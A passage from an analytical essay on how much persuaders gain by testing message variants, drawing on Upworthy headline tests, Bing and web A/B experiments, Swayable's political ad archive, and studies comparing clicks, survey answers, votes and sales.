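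The table also assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution, which is probably wrong. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) fitted several distributions to the effects in the archive after allowing for noise, and found that a normal distribution predicts too few extreme effects. The cartoon's lead, which was based on many clicks, should therefore shrink by less than the formula suggests. However, this analysis came out before the correction and started from all 32,487 experiments, so some of the surplus of extreme effects may come from the cache.

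### What wording explains

If researchers could identify the features that make headlines win, writers could use them without running a test. Robertson and colleagues examined whether emotional words were such a feature. They counted the positive and negative words in about 54,000 headlines from 12,448 tests, and compared headlines for the same story to separate the effect of the wording from that of the subject. For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 per cent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent.

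Those percentages are relative to an average click-through rate of only 1.39 per cent. A negative word raised the rate to about 1.42 per cent, which is one extra click for every 3,100 views, or one per headline in a typical Upworthy test. Robertson and colleagues could measure this effect very precisely because they analysed 205 million views, but an editor running one test could not have noticed it. The cartoon headline got nearly three times the click-through rate of its rival, a difference that would take 46 extra negative words to match at 2.3 per cent a word.

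The study's other coefficients allow a fairer comparison, because headlines can be chosen by more than one feature. Longer headlines got more clicks, and more complex ones got slightly fewer. A headline one standard deviation more negative than average had 1.5 per cent higher odds of a click. If the other coefficients are on the same scale, the corresponding changes in odds are about 4 per cent for length, 0.8 for positive words and 0.4 for complexity. If the four features are treated as independent, predictions that combine them have a standard deviation of 4.4 per cent. Picking the best of four headlines by those predictions would gain about 4.5 per cent over the average, compared with about 1.5 per cent for picking by negative words alone.

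Real gains would probably be lower, because headlines for the same story resemble each other more than headlines in general do. If τ is 20 per cent, the four features together have an r of about 0.22, compared with 0.81 for the test. The rules take little effort to apply and provide some information, but much less than 48 clicks do.

Robertson and colleagues published before the correction, and their sample covered the faulty months. The fault seems more likely to have blurred their estimates than to have reversed them, since there is no reason the cache would have shown negative headlines to keener readers. Even without the fault, the tests could not isolate the effect of negative words, because Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than single words, and a headline with more negative words usually differs in other ways too. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026)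 has the same limitation. It compares headlines phrased as questions with other headlines in 3,603 pairs from after the clean-up, and treats the result as the effect of a question headline as a whole, not of the question form.

In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) tested whether each of a long list of textual cues from psychology, marketing research and industry advice changed clicks at Upworthy. Collectively, the cues did affect clicks, but the earlier research and advice were often a poor guide to whether a particular cue would increase or reduce them.

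Theories about what makes a headline effective often conflict. According to Banerjee and Urminsky's literature review, withholding information can make people curious ("This is what happened when he said sorry!"), but vague messages can also seem less credible. Easy words make a text pleasant to read, but difficult ones can make the subject seem important. A persuader could use theories like these to justify almost any headline, so it took tests to find out which theory applied to Upworthy's readers.

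An article in State of Digital Publishing describes more than 31,000 randomised tests at Upworthy and the *Washington Post*, in which simple headlines got more clicks than complex ones. Harvard Magazine's *Simple Headlines Are Better* (2024) adds that the differences were small, and that journalists, unlike ordinary readers, paid no more attention to simple headlines than to complex ones. A journalist who judges headlines by their own reaction would therefore miss this effect.

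So the wording features that researchers can count seem to explain only a small part of why one headline beats another. The rest may depend on what the headline tells the reader. The three headlines about New York all led to the same article, but an editor had to notice that Yoko Ono was in it before a test could show that readers cared.

The largest coefficient that Robertson and colleagues report is for time, with the odds of a click about 27 per cent lower for stories published one standard deviation later in Upworthy's life. The researchers suggest that Upworthy's headlines worked best while the style was new, though changes in the site's layout or audience could also have contributed. Two years of constant testing did not keep click-through rates up, which counts against the idea that gains from selection simply accumulate. Other publishers had copied the style by then, and in March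 2015 Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologised, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". Facebook announced in 2016 that it was showing people less of that kind of content.

### Buttons, layouts and smaller gains

Tests of web pages usually find much smaller differences than tests of headlines. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman and Van den Bulte, 2022) analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform, which *Ranking by Lifts* (Basu and Berman, 2024) identifies as Optimizely. About 70 per cent of the changes had no true effect. Of the results significant at the 5 per cent level, 18 to 25 per cent were false alarms.

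If 700 of 1,000 changes do nothing, about 35 of those 700 will still come out significant in tests at the 5 per cent level. If one significant result in five is false, there are about 175 significant results, of which 140 are real. The tests therefore miss more than half of the 300 changes that have an effect. Some of the 700 changes counted as doing nothing presumably have effects too small to distinguish from zero, but a firm would gain little from finding them.

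Experimenters add to the errors by choosing when to stop a test based on its results. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, found that about 73 per cent of experimenters stopped a test just when a gain reached 90 per cent confidence. Measured effects rise and fall as data comes in, so stopping at a high point counts luck as part of the gain. Among the experiments stopped this way, the practice raised the share of false discoveries from 33 to 40 per cent. Upworthy's editors also watched the counts and stopped when they liked, so they could have made the same mistake.

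In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed thousands of tests at large companies and put the typical gain below 1 per cent, and rarely above 2 or 3 per cent. So they were suspicious when a study in the *Journal of Consumer Research* reported that rounding the corners of a web page's elements raised clicks by 55 per cent. The experiment had 919 visits, with 32 clicks on the square version and 53 on the round one. In a test that small, a gain had to be about 50 per cent or more to be statistically significant, so any significant gain would look very large even if the true effect was small.

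Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on SeaWorld Orlando's website and two Norwegian shopping sites, with between 1.9 and 2.9 million users each. Round buttons gained 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 per cent, and none of these gains was significant at the 5 per cent level. The original estimate was at least 75 times the size of any later one, an extreme example of the winner's curse.

Small gains can still add up over many rounds of testing, but slowly. The same article describes 250 experiments on Airbnb's search results that together raised bookings and other conversions by 6 per cent over a year and a half. The average successful experiment contributed 0.3 per cent, which implies about twenty successes, or one in every twelve or thirteen attempts.

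Headline variants differ more in their effects than button variants do, because a new headline can tell the reader about something the old one left out, while a round button leads to the same purchase as a square one. Mature sites have also already made their most obvious improvements. The τ for button shapes is therefore so small that a company testing only those can have millions of users and near-perfect measurement and still gain almost nothing.

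### Letting a program assemble the pages

Evolutionary optimisation automates both creating variants and choosing between them. People supply several options for each part of a page, such as the headline, picture and button, and a program combines them at random into a first generation of pages. The program shows these to visitors, keeps the combinations that get the best response, and mixes and alters them to make the next generation. Ten parts with four options each allow just over a million pages, far more than a company could compare in ordinary A/B tests.

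This is close to fully blind persuasion, but the program can only rearrange material that people supply. For example, it might find that a certain headline works well with a certain picture. The winner's curse is a particular problem here because the final page has come out ahead in many noisy comparisons in a row, and the companies that sell such software have a reason to advertise its highest score.

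### One change in 1,466

Azevedo and colleagues examined 1,466 experiments that Microsoft ran on Bing's search ranking and interface, with an average of 19 million users each. None of the changes tested was a persuasive message. The main measure was the success rate, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted.

Most of the changes tested had almost no effect. The middle half of the measured effects fell within a range of 0.036 per cent, and the average standard error was 0.029 per cent, so many of these effects were largely noise. But the best change raised the success rate by 1.525 per cent, which is 24 standard deviations above the average and would essentially never happen if the effects followed a bell curve. Practitioners at Microsoft value a 1 per cent improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars.

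That single experiment accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance in all 1,466 results. Without it, the standard deviation falls from 0.063 to 0.049 per cent. A company that had skipped that test would have noticeably misjudged the value of testing, and one that had run only fifty tests would probably have seen no comparable result.

Results this extreme can also come from broken experiments. For example, a change that makes the software better at recording clicks will seem to make users click more. Azevedo and colleagues therefore discarded every experiment with signs of faulty data before they measured the tails, though they could not rule out undetected errors.

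Because the tails are this fat, "A/B Testing with Fat Tails" recommends that Bing run more and smaller tests. Bing could run 20 per cent more tests if it stopped letting staff reject ideas before testing them. The recommendation rests partly on experience at Bing, where people came up with the winning ideas, but the experimenters had found that they were poor at judging which ideas were valuable and that the best ones sometimes came from unexpected places.

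The results also depend heavily on what Bing measured. Azevedo and colleagues looked at two measures of how much people used Bing in the long run, which its engineers considered more important than the success rate. The measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.158 per cent and an average standard error of 0.158 per cent on one measure, and 0.083 and 0.092 per cent on the other. Even with 19 million users per test, the effects varied about as much as they would have from noise alone, so choosing changes by either measure would have been close to choosing at random.

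## What campaigns' own ad tests show about changing votes

Political campaigns often test their advertisements against a control group but rarely publish the results. Hewitt and colleagues obtained an unusually large archive of these tests from Swayable, an American company that runs them for Democratic and other left-leaning organisations. The archive contains all 146 of Swayable's experiments from the 2018 and 2020 elections on videos promoting or attacking a candidate. They covered 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns and had about half a million respondents. Because the archive is complete, campaigns could not withhold tests of advertisements that failed, or of successful ones they wanted to keep from opponents.

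A campaign uploaded several videos and named the voters it wanted to reach, such as those in one state. Swayable recruited people online and showed each of them either one of the advertisements or a *placebo*, a public service film on a topic such as smoking or texting while driving. Respondents then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for the candidate, and the researchers rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 100. A one-point effect is a small shift in stated likelihood and doesn't mean that one voter in a hundred changed sides. When Hewitt and colleagues instead counted each answer as a vote for or against, the average effects were slightly larger.

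The 2018 tests had two flaws. Swayable showed the same video to everyone who arrived within the same one to four minutes, so the researchers had to widen their margins of error. Upworthy's cache caused a more severe version of this problem. People who saw the placebo were also more likely to skip the voting question, probably because they had never heard of the candidate. The skipped answers may have distorted the average effect for 2018, but they affected all the advertisements in an experiment alike, so they should not have changed the differences between them.

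### Separating real differences from noise

A *meta-analysis*, which pools the results of many experiments, treats variation in the measured effects beyond what noise alone would produce as real differences. This excess variance, τ², is roughly the variance of the measured effects minus their average squared standard error. The calculation also has to allow for the error that advertisements in the same experiment share because they have the same placebo group.

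The excess spread can be hard to detect. If each presidential advertisement's score has a standard error of 0.56 points, as in the earlier example, then equally good advertisements would produce scores with a standard deviation of 0.56. A τ of 0.34 raises this only to 0.66. With ten advertisements, the standard deviation of the scores is uncertain by about 24 per cent, which is more than the difference between 0.56 and 0.66. With the archive's 292 presidential advertisements, the uncertainty is about 4 per cent. The researchers drew samples of different sizes from the archive in the study's *Online Appendix* and found that somebody who had seen only a few advertisements could conclude almost anything about how much they differ.

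The results fall into three groups. *Downballot* races are below the presidency, such as those for Congress or governor. The last column applies the gain formula to four advertisements, about the average number per experiment.

| Elections | Advertisements | People per advertisement | Average effect on vote choice (points) | τ | τ within one experiment | Lead of the best of four with perfect measurement |
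|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 downballot | 137 | 479 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 2020 downballot | 189 | 348 | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 2020 presidential | 292 | 717 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The spread in effects within one experiment matters most to a campaign, because it can only choose among its own advertisements. That spread was clearly more than zero in 2018 and in the presidential race. In the 2020 downballot races, its 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 0.78 points, so each campaign's advertisements may have been almost equally effective.

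Hewitt and colleagues put the average ratio of τ to the average effect at 0.51, so advertisements are commonly 50 per cent more or less effective than the average one. But the ratio was 0.63 in 2018 and 0.40 in both groups from 2020. With real measurements, the gain is also smaller than the last column shows. A presidential campaign that picked the highest-scoring of four advertisements, each tested on 717 viewers, would gain about 0.17 points, or 20 per cent, over the average advertisement. Raising the test's accuracy from about 0.5 to 0.9 would take roughly 8,800 viewers per advertisement.

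### What a test is worth in votes

To estimate what these differences mean in votes, Hewitt and colleagues simulated a US Senate campaign. They used an earlier estimate by Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw that television advertising costs $200 per net vote. At that price, a campaign that spends $1 million showing an average advertisement gains 5,000 votes, and one that spends $5 million gains 25,000. The simulated campaign could instead spend part of its budget making several advertisements, at $15,000 each, and testing them, at $2.50 per respondent, then spend the rest showing the top scorer. The researchers ran 10,000 simulated tests for each combination of the number of advertisements and the number of respondents to find which won the most votes.

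When the ratio was 0.51, the best plan was to spend 10 to 13 per cent of the budget on testing. The best share was 13 to 17 per cent when the ratio was 1.01, and zero when it was 0.01. Testing added 1,581 votes to the 5,000 that the $1 million campaign would have won without it, an increase of 32 per cent. It added 15,197 votes to the $5 million campaign's 25,000, an increase of 61 per cent. These gains are net of the cost of testing, so the winning advertisement must have been about 50 per cent better than average in the smaller campaign and about 80 per cent better in the larger one.

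Five times the budget bought nearly ten times the extra votes. The richer campaign can make more advertisements, test them on more people and show the best one more often. Its extra votes cost $124 each, compared with $152 for the smaller campaign. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that experiments increase the influence of money in elections.

In a state where five million people vote, 15,197 votes are 0.3 per cent of the total, enough to decide only a very close race. Kokotajlo worried about tools that make one side's ideas spread even 10 per cent better, and these gains in votes per dollar are well above 10 per cent. But the ads change few votes to begin with, and the other side can run tests too.

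Few campaigns in the archive tested on the scale the simulation's results support. The average experiment had about 3,400 respondents, who would cost about $8,500 at the simulation's prices, compared with $100,000 for a tenth of a $1 million budget. The gains also depend on the ratio of 0.51. At the 2020 ratio of 0.40, they would fall to roughly 20 per cent for the smaller campaign and 40 per cent for the larger one.

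The *Online Appendix* gives an example in which a campaign makes six advertisements instead of one and tests them on 20,000 people. This costs an extra $125,000 and brings in about 1,500 more votes, at $83 each, less than half the price of buying votes with more airtime. In this example the winning advertisement is only 30 per cent better than average, which is hard to reconcile with the main simulation, where a similar outlay makes the winner about 50 per cent better. The gain formula also gives at least 50 per cent unless the test is much noisier than one with 20,000 respondents ought to be. Testing looks like a good investment on either figure, but its exact return is uncertain.

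A campaign loses more by underestimating how much advertisements differ than by overestimating it. If it believes they are all about equally good, it won't test and will lose the whole gain from testing. If it overestimates the ratio by 0.50, it moves only about 3 per cent of its budget from airtime to testing, and it gets a somewhat better advertisement in return. Since a campaign with a dozen results of its own can hardly estimate τ, it should probably err towards more testing.

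All these vote totals rest on the untested assumption that every advertisement's effect shrinks by the same proportion when it moves from a survey to television. The researchers estimate that one viewing in a survey changes stated vote intention about a hundred times as much as one television exposure changes actual votes. If the best advertisements lose a larger share of their effect than the others do, the percentage gains are too high.

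Four of the eight researchers, including Swayable's chief executive, James Slezak, declared a financial interest in the company, which sells the kind of test that the article recommends. Hewitt had worked there for part of 2020. However, the academic authors analysed the data themselves, under an agreement that let them publish whatever they found, and they filed their plans for the main analysis in advance.

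### Rules that failed at the next election

Campaigns would need fewer tests if they knew what makes an advertisement persuasive. Hewitt and colleagues collected ideas about this from academic research and from practitioners, and had research assistants rate every video on the features these ideas involved. The features included the video's tone, who delivered the message, which emotions it tried to evoke, whether it gave facts about the candidate or about policy, how expensive it looked and whether it asked for a vote. They then examined whether each feature was consistently associated with larger effects across elections.

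Only one of the 39 such comparisons gave a consistent result. "Pushy" advertisements, which tell viewers directly what to think or do, made people like the candidate more in both groups of 2020 elections, but did not reliably change how they meant to vote. Pushiness was also one of the features the assistants agreed on least.

A campaign that relied on the 2018 results in 2020 could easily have been misled. In 2018, advertisements mainly about the candidate moved vote choice by 2.2 points more than the others, almost as large as the average advertisement's whole effect. In 2020, they did 0.5 points worse than the others in downballot races and 0.1 points worse in the presidential race.

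Within individual elections, the twelve main features together explained about 32 per cent of the variation in effects on vote choice in 2018, 39 per cent in the 2020 downballot races and none in the presidential race. The article gives 32 per cent as the highest of these figures, an error that *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects. Since r is the square root of the share explained, 39 per cent corresponds to an r of 0.62, better than the 0.52 of a test with 717 people per presidential advertisement. But the researchers found these patterns from the test results, and a campaign could use them to choose advertisements only if it knew in advance which pattern its own election would follow.

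Requiring a significant result in the same direction at every election is also a strict standard, which a feature with a small but steady benefit could fail. Two of the twelve main features had positive estimates for vote choice in all three groups. The ratings were also fairly crude. An assistant can record that an advertisement mentions a candidate's past, but not that voters in this district remember a certain factory closing. The archive is therefore stronger evidence against general rules of persuasion than against the value of knowing a particular audience. It doesn't settle whether experienced people can pick the winner by watching the advertisements.

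Features of an advertisement, like those of a headline, tend to occur together. *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (2026) examines candidates' appearances in their own advertisements. Candidates appear in a little more than half of presidential advertisements, but less often in attacks, where they might suffer a backlash. Comparing advertisements with and without the candidate therefore mixes the effect of the candidate's appearance with that of a less hostile tone, unless the analysis adjusts for tone and content. Hewitt and colleagues recommend the approach in Blumenau and Lauderdale's *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (2024), which randomises each feature separately. That design can show how much following a rule about rhetoric would increase persuasion, but finished advertisements also differ in many ways that no list of features covers.

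Research outside politics gives a similar picture. In 2021, O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 30 meta-analyses of message design choices and, according to Hewitt and colleagues, concluded that the same choice can have quite different effects from one use to the next. The review's title states more bluntly that such choices "don't make much difference" and "can't be counted on". This is a bigger problem for rules than for tests, because a design choice that helps in one place and hurts in another gives a rule an r near zero, while a test only has to find what works in the case at hand. But the review compares one design choice at a time, so it gives no τ for whole messages.

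### Presidential advertisements in 2016 and flu messages

For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran their own tests during the 2016 presidential election. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans and showed them one or two of the week's most prominent advertisements, or a car insurance commercial as a placebo. They tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The average advertisement moved vote intention by 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true average could be zero.

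They estimated that the true effects on vote intention had a standard deviation of about 2 points, and called this small. That is small if the question is whether a single advertisement can transform an election, but it would be very large for a campaign choosing between advertisements. It is about six times the τ in the 2020 presidential race, and picking the best of ten advertisements with perfect measurement would add about 3 points. But the data are compatible with no differences at all (P = 0.07). The uncertainty of the average suggests that the estimates for single advertisements had standard errors of three or four points, so a spread of 2 points is hard to tell from noise. Hewitt and colleagues' smaller figure is more believable because they had far more respondents.

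Coppock and colleagues also tested whether advertising works much better in some circumstances. They compared attack ads with promotional ads, candidates' ads with those of outside groups, battleground states with other states, the primaries with the general election, and Democrats with Republicans and independents. None of these made a large difference, though Democrats responded more to ads for their own side. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects eight numbers in the article without changing its conclusions.

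Choosing advertisements by testing them depends on their effects being stable, because a campaign tests an advertisement in one week and shows it in others. Coppock and colleagues showed seven of the advertisements in more than one week and found no significant change in how well they worked. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed other researchers' tests of advertisements about policy and found that those that did better at first also tended to do better six months later. Both results are encouraging, but Coppock and colleagues could have missed a considerable change because they sampled only 1,000 or 2,000 people a week.

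Campaigns had already screened the advertisements in both studies to some extent. Hewitt and colleagues could analyse only advertisements that somebody had paid to produce, and Coppock and colleagues chose theirs from the most prominent ones on air. Rough ideas probably vary more in persuasiveness than finished advertisements do, so these figures may understate how much a campaign could gain by testing scripts before filming.

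Hewitt and colleagues compare their results with a *megastudy*, a single large experiment that tests many messages. In it, Milkman and colleagues (2022) tested 22 messages encouraging flu vaccination on about 680,000 people. All 22 increased vaccination rates, by one to three percentage points.

If 22 results from a bell curve span two points, their standard deviation is about 0.5 points. With some 30,000 people per message, the standard error is at most 0.3 points, so τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, is a little over 0.4 points. Picking the top scorer would then gain about 0.7 points over the average message, or roughly a third more if the average effect was about two points. This rough estimate suggests that the effects of vaccination messages vary about as much as those of the 2020 political advertisements.

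The health department would gain less from testing its ten letters. With 2,000 residents per letter, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so a τ of 0.43 gives an r of 0.36. The top-scoring letter would be better than the average one by about 0.24 points, or about one extra vaccination per 400 letters. A letter telling residents about evening hours they didn't know about would need only a modest effect to beat that.

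### Testing since 2024

Testing had become routine by the 2024 election. Swayable tested advertisements in 6 of the 30 closest races for the House of Representatives in 2018 and in 20 of 36 in 2022. Future Forward was the largest *super PAC* in October 2024. Super PACs may spend unlimited money on elections as long as they stay independent of the candidates. According to a *New York Times* report quoted by Political Wire (2024), Future Forward tested thousands of messages, posts and advertisements, ranked them and approved only those that did well with voters. Ad makers produced roughly 20 potential commercials for it to choose from.

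If those commercials varied in effectiveness as much as the 2020 presidential ones, perfect measurement would identify the best of 20, which would be 0.63 points better than average, while testing each on 717 viewers would produce a top scorer 0.33 points better than average. Future Forward had enough money to get close to the 0.63-point gain. Its advertising would then have been about 75 per cent more effective than an average commercial, but would still have shifted responses by only about 1.5 points in a survey taken right after viewing.

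The figures for more recent tests come from companies that sell testing. Grow Progress' *Building a Downballot Testing Plan* reports an average effect of about 1.5 points for some 550 messages about congressional races in 2024, compared with 1.1 points for messages about the presidential race. The gap in effect between advertisements at the 25th and 75th percentiles was about 40 per cent wider in House races than in the presidential race. In Hewitt and colleagues' 2020 data, τ was also about 40 per cent larger in downballot races. However, the company's gap may include noise, and tests for House races may be noisier because it costs more to find respondents in a single district.

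Testing therefore seems to offer the most to the campaigns that can least afford it. Grow Progress notes that a House campaign that spends the recommended 10 to 13 per cent of its budget on testing may still be able to pay for only a few small tests. Its solution is a shared library of more than 7,000 tested messages. In the 2024 congressional tests, advertisements about infrastructure averaged 2.5 points and a handful about climate change averaged −1.6. The company warns against reading too much into such small groups. The change between 2018 and 2020 is another reason for caution, because campaigns would be taking rules from past results, and rules from one election worked badly at the next.

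Grow Progress' *Contrast, Don't Just Criticize* shows how easily a single test can lead to a new rule. The company assigned 6,000 American adults to a placebo or one of six messages about the 2026 elections. Two messages were positive, two were negative and two contrasted Republican failures with Democratic achievements. Each pair had one message about the cost of living and one about healthcare. The company reports that contrast made the difference, and credits the framing rather than the quality of the arguments. But two messages are too few to represent a tone. If messages with the same tone differ as much as the 2020 downballot advertisements did, one pair could easily come out ahead because it happened to contain a good message. Hewitt and colleagues also examined contrast and found that it did not consistently predict larger effects.

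Swayable concludes almost the opposite from its own tests, that the topic matters less than the execution. *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, an article by Packer on the company's website, reports that the top 10 per cent of advertisements were persuasive whatever issue they covered. But the top 10 per cent in any set of noisy tests will look good. With about 350 viewers per advertisement and the same 15-point variation in answers as before, the top tenth of a large set of equally effective advertisements would score about 1.4 points above the average by luck.

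Packer also reports that campaigns measure the most persuasion when they test early concepts, refine them and test again. This is the closest these records come to evidence on repeated rounds of selection, where the theory allows the largest gains. But campaigns that can afford several rounds can probably also afford better writers. A fair comparison would randomly assign some campaigns to test once and others to test repeatedly, then measure how well their final advertisements persuade new viewers.

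## Whether the available feedback measures persuasion

Selecting among variants improves only what the persuader measures. Upworthy's tests found headlines that attracted clicks, and Swayable's found advertisements that changed people's answers to a survey question soon after viewing, but neither company measured votes.

Clicks arrive within minutes and cost a publisher almost nothing, since it would show the page anyway. Survey answers cost a few dollars each, but a survey with a control group can measure a change of opinion. Persuaders usually want votes or purchases, but elections are rare, ballots are secret, and purchases depend on so many other things that the effect of a single message is hard to detect.

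### Why votes need more people than clicks

Suppose one headline has a click-through rate of 1.5 per cent and another does 20 per cent better, at 1.8. Suppose also that one advertisement leaves a candidate with 50 per cent of the vote and another with 50.3. Both gaps are 0.3 percentage points. For a test to have an 80 per cent chance of finding such a gap at the 5 per cent significance level, the number of people who must see each variant is

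n = 7.85 × (v₁ + v₂) / d²

where d is the gap and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the outcome under the two variants. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p × (1 − p), which is 0.0148 and 0.0177 for the headlines and 0.25 for each advertisement. With a d of 0.003, each headline needs about 28,000 views and each advertisement about 436,000 voters, 15 times as many. Almost nobody clicks on either headline, so a few extra clicks stand out, while votes split evenly and vary as much as a yes-or-no outcome can.

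Researchers can reduce this noise by asking survey respondents about their politics beforehand. If that leaves a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier example, 39,000 respondents per advertisement are enough. At $2.50 per respondent, the survey costs about $98,000 per advertisement. The click test costs between $28 and $140 per variant, at the $1 to $5 per thousand showings that Lewis and Rao (2013) give in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*.

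Advertisements also have much smaller effects in the field than in surveys. If one television exposure has a hundredth of the effect of a survey viewing, as Hewitt and colleagues estimated, a gap of 0.3 points shrinks to 0.003. Detecting a gap 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many people, so a test on actual votes would need more than four billion voters per advertisement if each voter saw it once.

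### Measuring sales

Purchases are even noisier than votes. Lewis and Rao, economists at Google and Microsoft, analysed 25 randomised experiments covering $2.8 million of advertising by large American retailers and financial firms. Their typical retail campaign costs 14 cents per customer. The average customer spends $7 with the retailer during the two-week campaign, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot.

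If half of each sale is profit, a campaign with a healthy 25 per cent return raises sales by 35 cents per customer. An experiment on 200,000 people, half of whom see no advertisement, would detect this effect 26 per cent of the time. With two million people, it would detect the effect about 95 per cent of the time. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports that the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. According to a World Bank blog post on the study, only 3 of the 25 experiments were large enough to tell a return of zero from one of 50 per cent.

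However, picking the better of two advertisements is easier than measuring how much either one earns. Suppose the true effects of advertisements on sales have a standard deviation of half the average effect, as the effects of political advertisements on survey answers do. A retailer that shows each of the two advertisements to 100,000 people then has a selection accuracy of 0.59 and picks the better one 70 per cent of the time. So an experiment of the size that Lewis and Rao call "hopelessly underpowered" could still be useful for choosing between them. If the standard deviation is only a tenth of the average effect, the selection accuracy is 0.15 and the retailer picks correctly 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

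Lewis and Rao argue that firms face little "selective pressure" on how much they advertise because they learn so little about the returns. They find that similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising.

### Whether the most-clicked messages are the most persuasive

A persuader who can't afford to measure sales or votes can choose messages by their clicks and hope that clicks correlate with persuasion. Few studies have measured both for the same messages, and their results are mixed.

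Adena and Hager (2020), in *Does online fundraising increase charitable giving?*, ran a trial across 7,686 German postal codes. For two weeks, Facebook users in some areas saw a Save the Children video designed to arouse empathy, users in other areas saw one about the charity's effectiveness, and users in a control group of areas saw neither. The charity supplied records of all its donations, so the researchers could count gifts from people who never clicked on the videos.

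The empathy video got 7,182 clicks per million showings and the effectiveness video 6,636, a clear difference. During the campaign, the empathy video also seemed to raise more money, an extra €27.50 per million inhabitants per day compared with €3.96. But over the whole period to the end of December, the effectiveness video was ahead, by €20.73 to €14.58.

Adena and Hager warn that clicks may therefore be a misleading guide to donations. But neither difference in donations was statistically significant, and the two long-term estimates each have a standard error of more than €11, so the empathy video may have been better throughout. The trial shows more clearly that clicks are a much more precise measure than donations. The difference between the videos in clicks was easy to detect, but the trial could not detect one in donations even though it covered almost the whole of Germany.

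In Campaigns & Elections' *Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?*, Nathaniel Lubin, one of the researchers on the Swayable archive, makes the stronger claim that engagement and persuasion "really are uncorrelated." Lubin had helped run the Meme Factory, a project that made rough videos quickly and tested them on Facebook. It measured engagement mainly by the time people spent with a video, and persuasion by comparison with a control group. Lubin reports that the best videos overall did not come first on either measure.

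The interview gives no figures, and a noisy test of persuasion would hide a moderate correlation. If the test's accuracy is 0.52, a true correlation of 0.4 will be measured as about 0.2, which is hard to distinguish from zero with only thirty videos.

Much more data exist on purchases that follow a click. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, analysed 2,226 advertising experiments on Meta's platforms, all with control groups. They examined last-click attribution, a standard method that credits a purchase to the last advertisement the buyer clicked in the previous seven days. The credited purchases explained only 19 per cent of the variation in how many extra purchases a dollar of advertising caused, which implies a correlation of at least 0.44. On the cruder question of whether a campaign was worth its money, last-click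 attribution disagreed with the experiments in 12 to 20 per cent of cases. But the campaigns came from different companies, and the correlation could be higher or lower among variants of one message.

Sometimes clicks are the only feedback a persuader can use. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) used advertisements on X to encourage people to follow accounts with reliable health information. Changes to the platform made it impossible to count new followers for every advertisement, so the study used clicks, 296 from 28,582 showings, as an upper limit on how many people could have followed.

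Clicks matter more when the advertiser wants an immediate response. In *No Better Than Soup?*, Barrett and McGregor (2025) point out that campaigns run many Facebook advertisements to collect email addresses or donations, not to change votes. But when they showed survey respondents Facebook advertisements from the 2020 Biden and Trump campaigns, they found no effect on either kind of goal.

### Whether survey winners win in the field

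Some evidence suggests that surveys can substitute for measuring behaviour. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results within 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. The relative effectiveness of the versions was "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This supports using surveys to compare general kinds of message, but it is weaker evidence that whichever of ten particular advertisements does best in a survey will also change behaviour the most.

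Asking people which messages they like is less reliable. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested advertisements written by language models both in surveys and in live campaigns on Meta's platforms. The advertisements' appeal in the surveys could differ from how users responded in the live campaigns. Swayable avoids this problem by measuring vote intentions instead.

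Researchers have struggled to find any effect in field experiments during general elections. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months of a general election moved vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Their own experiments, in which canvassers talked to voters on the doorstep, averaged zero. They conclude that the best estimate of the effect of mail, phone calls and canvassing is zero, and they guess the same for television and online advertising, for which they have less evidence.

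The effects were larger when voters had no party label to rely on. In votes on ballot measures, the average effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0.

These findings are compatible with those from the Swayable archive, which Broockman also helped to analyse. An effect of 0.85 points in a survey would shrink to 0.0085 points at a hundredth of the size, far too small for any of these experiments to detect. Repeated showings could still add up to an effect that matters in a close race.

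But these field experiments are too imprecise to show a campaign which message is best. Of the 29 estimates from the last two months of general elections, one has a margin of error of 0.5 points. The other 28 have margins of nearly 1.8 points or more, at least five times the standard deviation of true effects that the Swayable tests found among presidential advertisements. The 29 estimates also differ by little more than noise would produce, so they give no clear sign that some approaches work better than others.

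Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomised field trial of social media advertisements and measured actual votes instead of stated intentions. They found a small effect on vote share and estimated it fairly precisely.

Kalla and Broockman's canvassing partner did learn from field experiments during a campaign. It tested its approach in several states early in the electoral cycle to find which groups of voters responded, something that had been hard to predict. It then concentrated on those groups, apparently with success. The partner used blind selection to choose its audience and left its message largely unchanged. Kalla and Broockman caution that this works only in some elections and takes considerable resources.

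### How fading effects can change the winner

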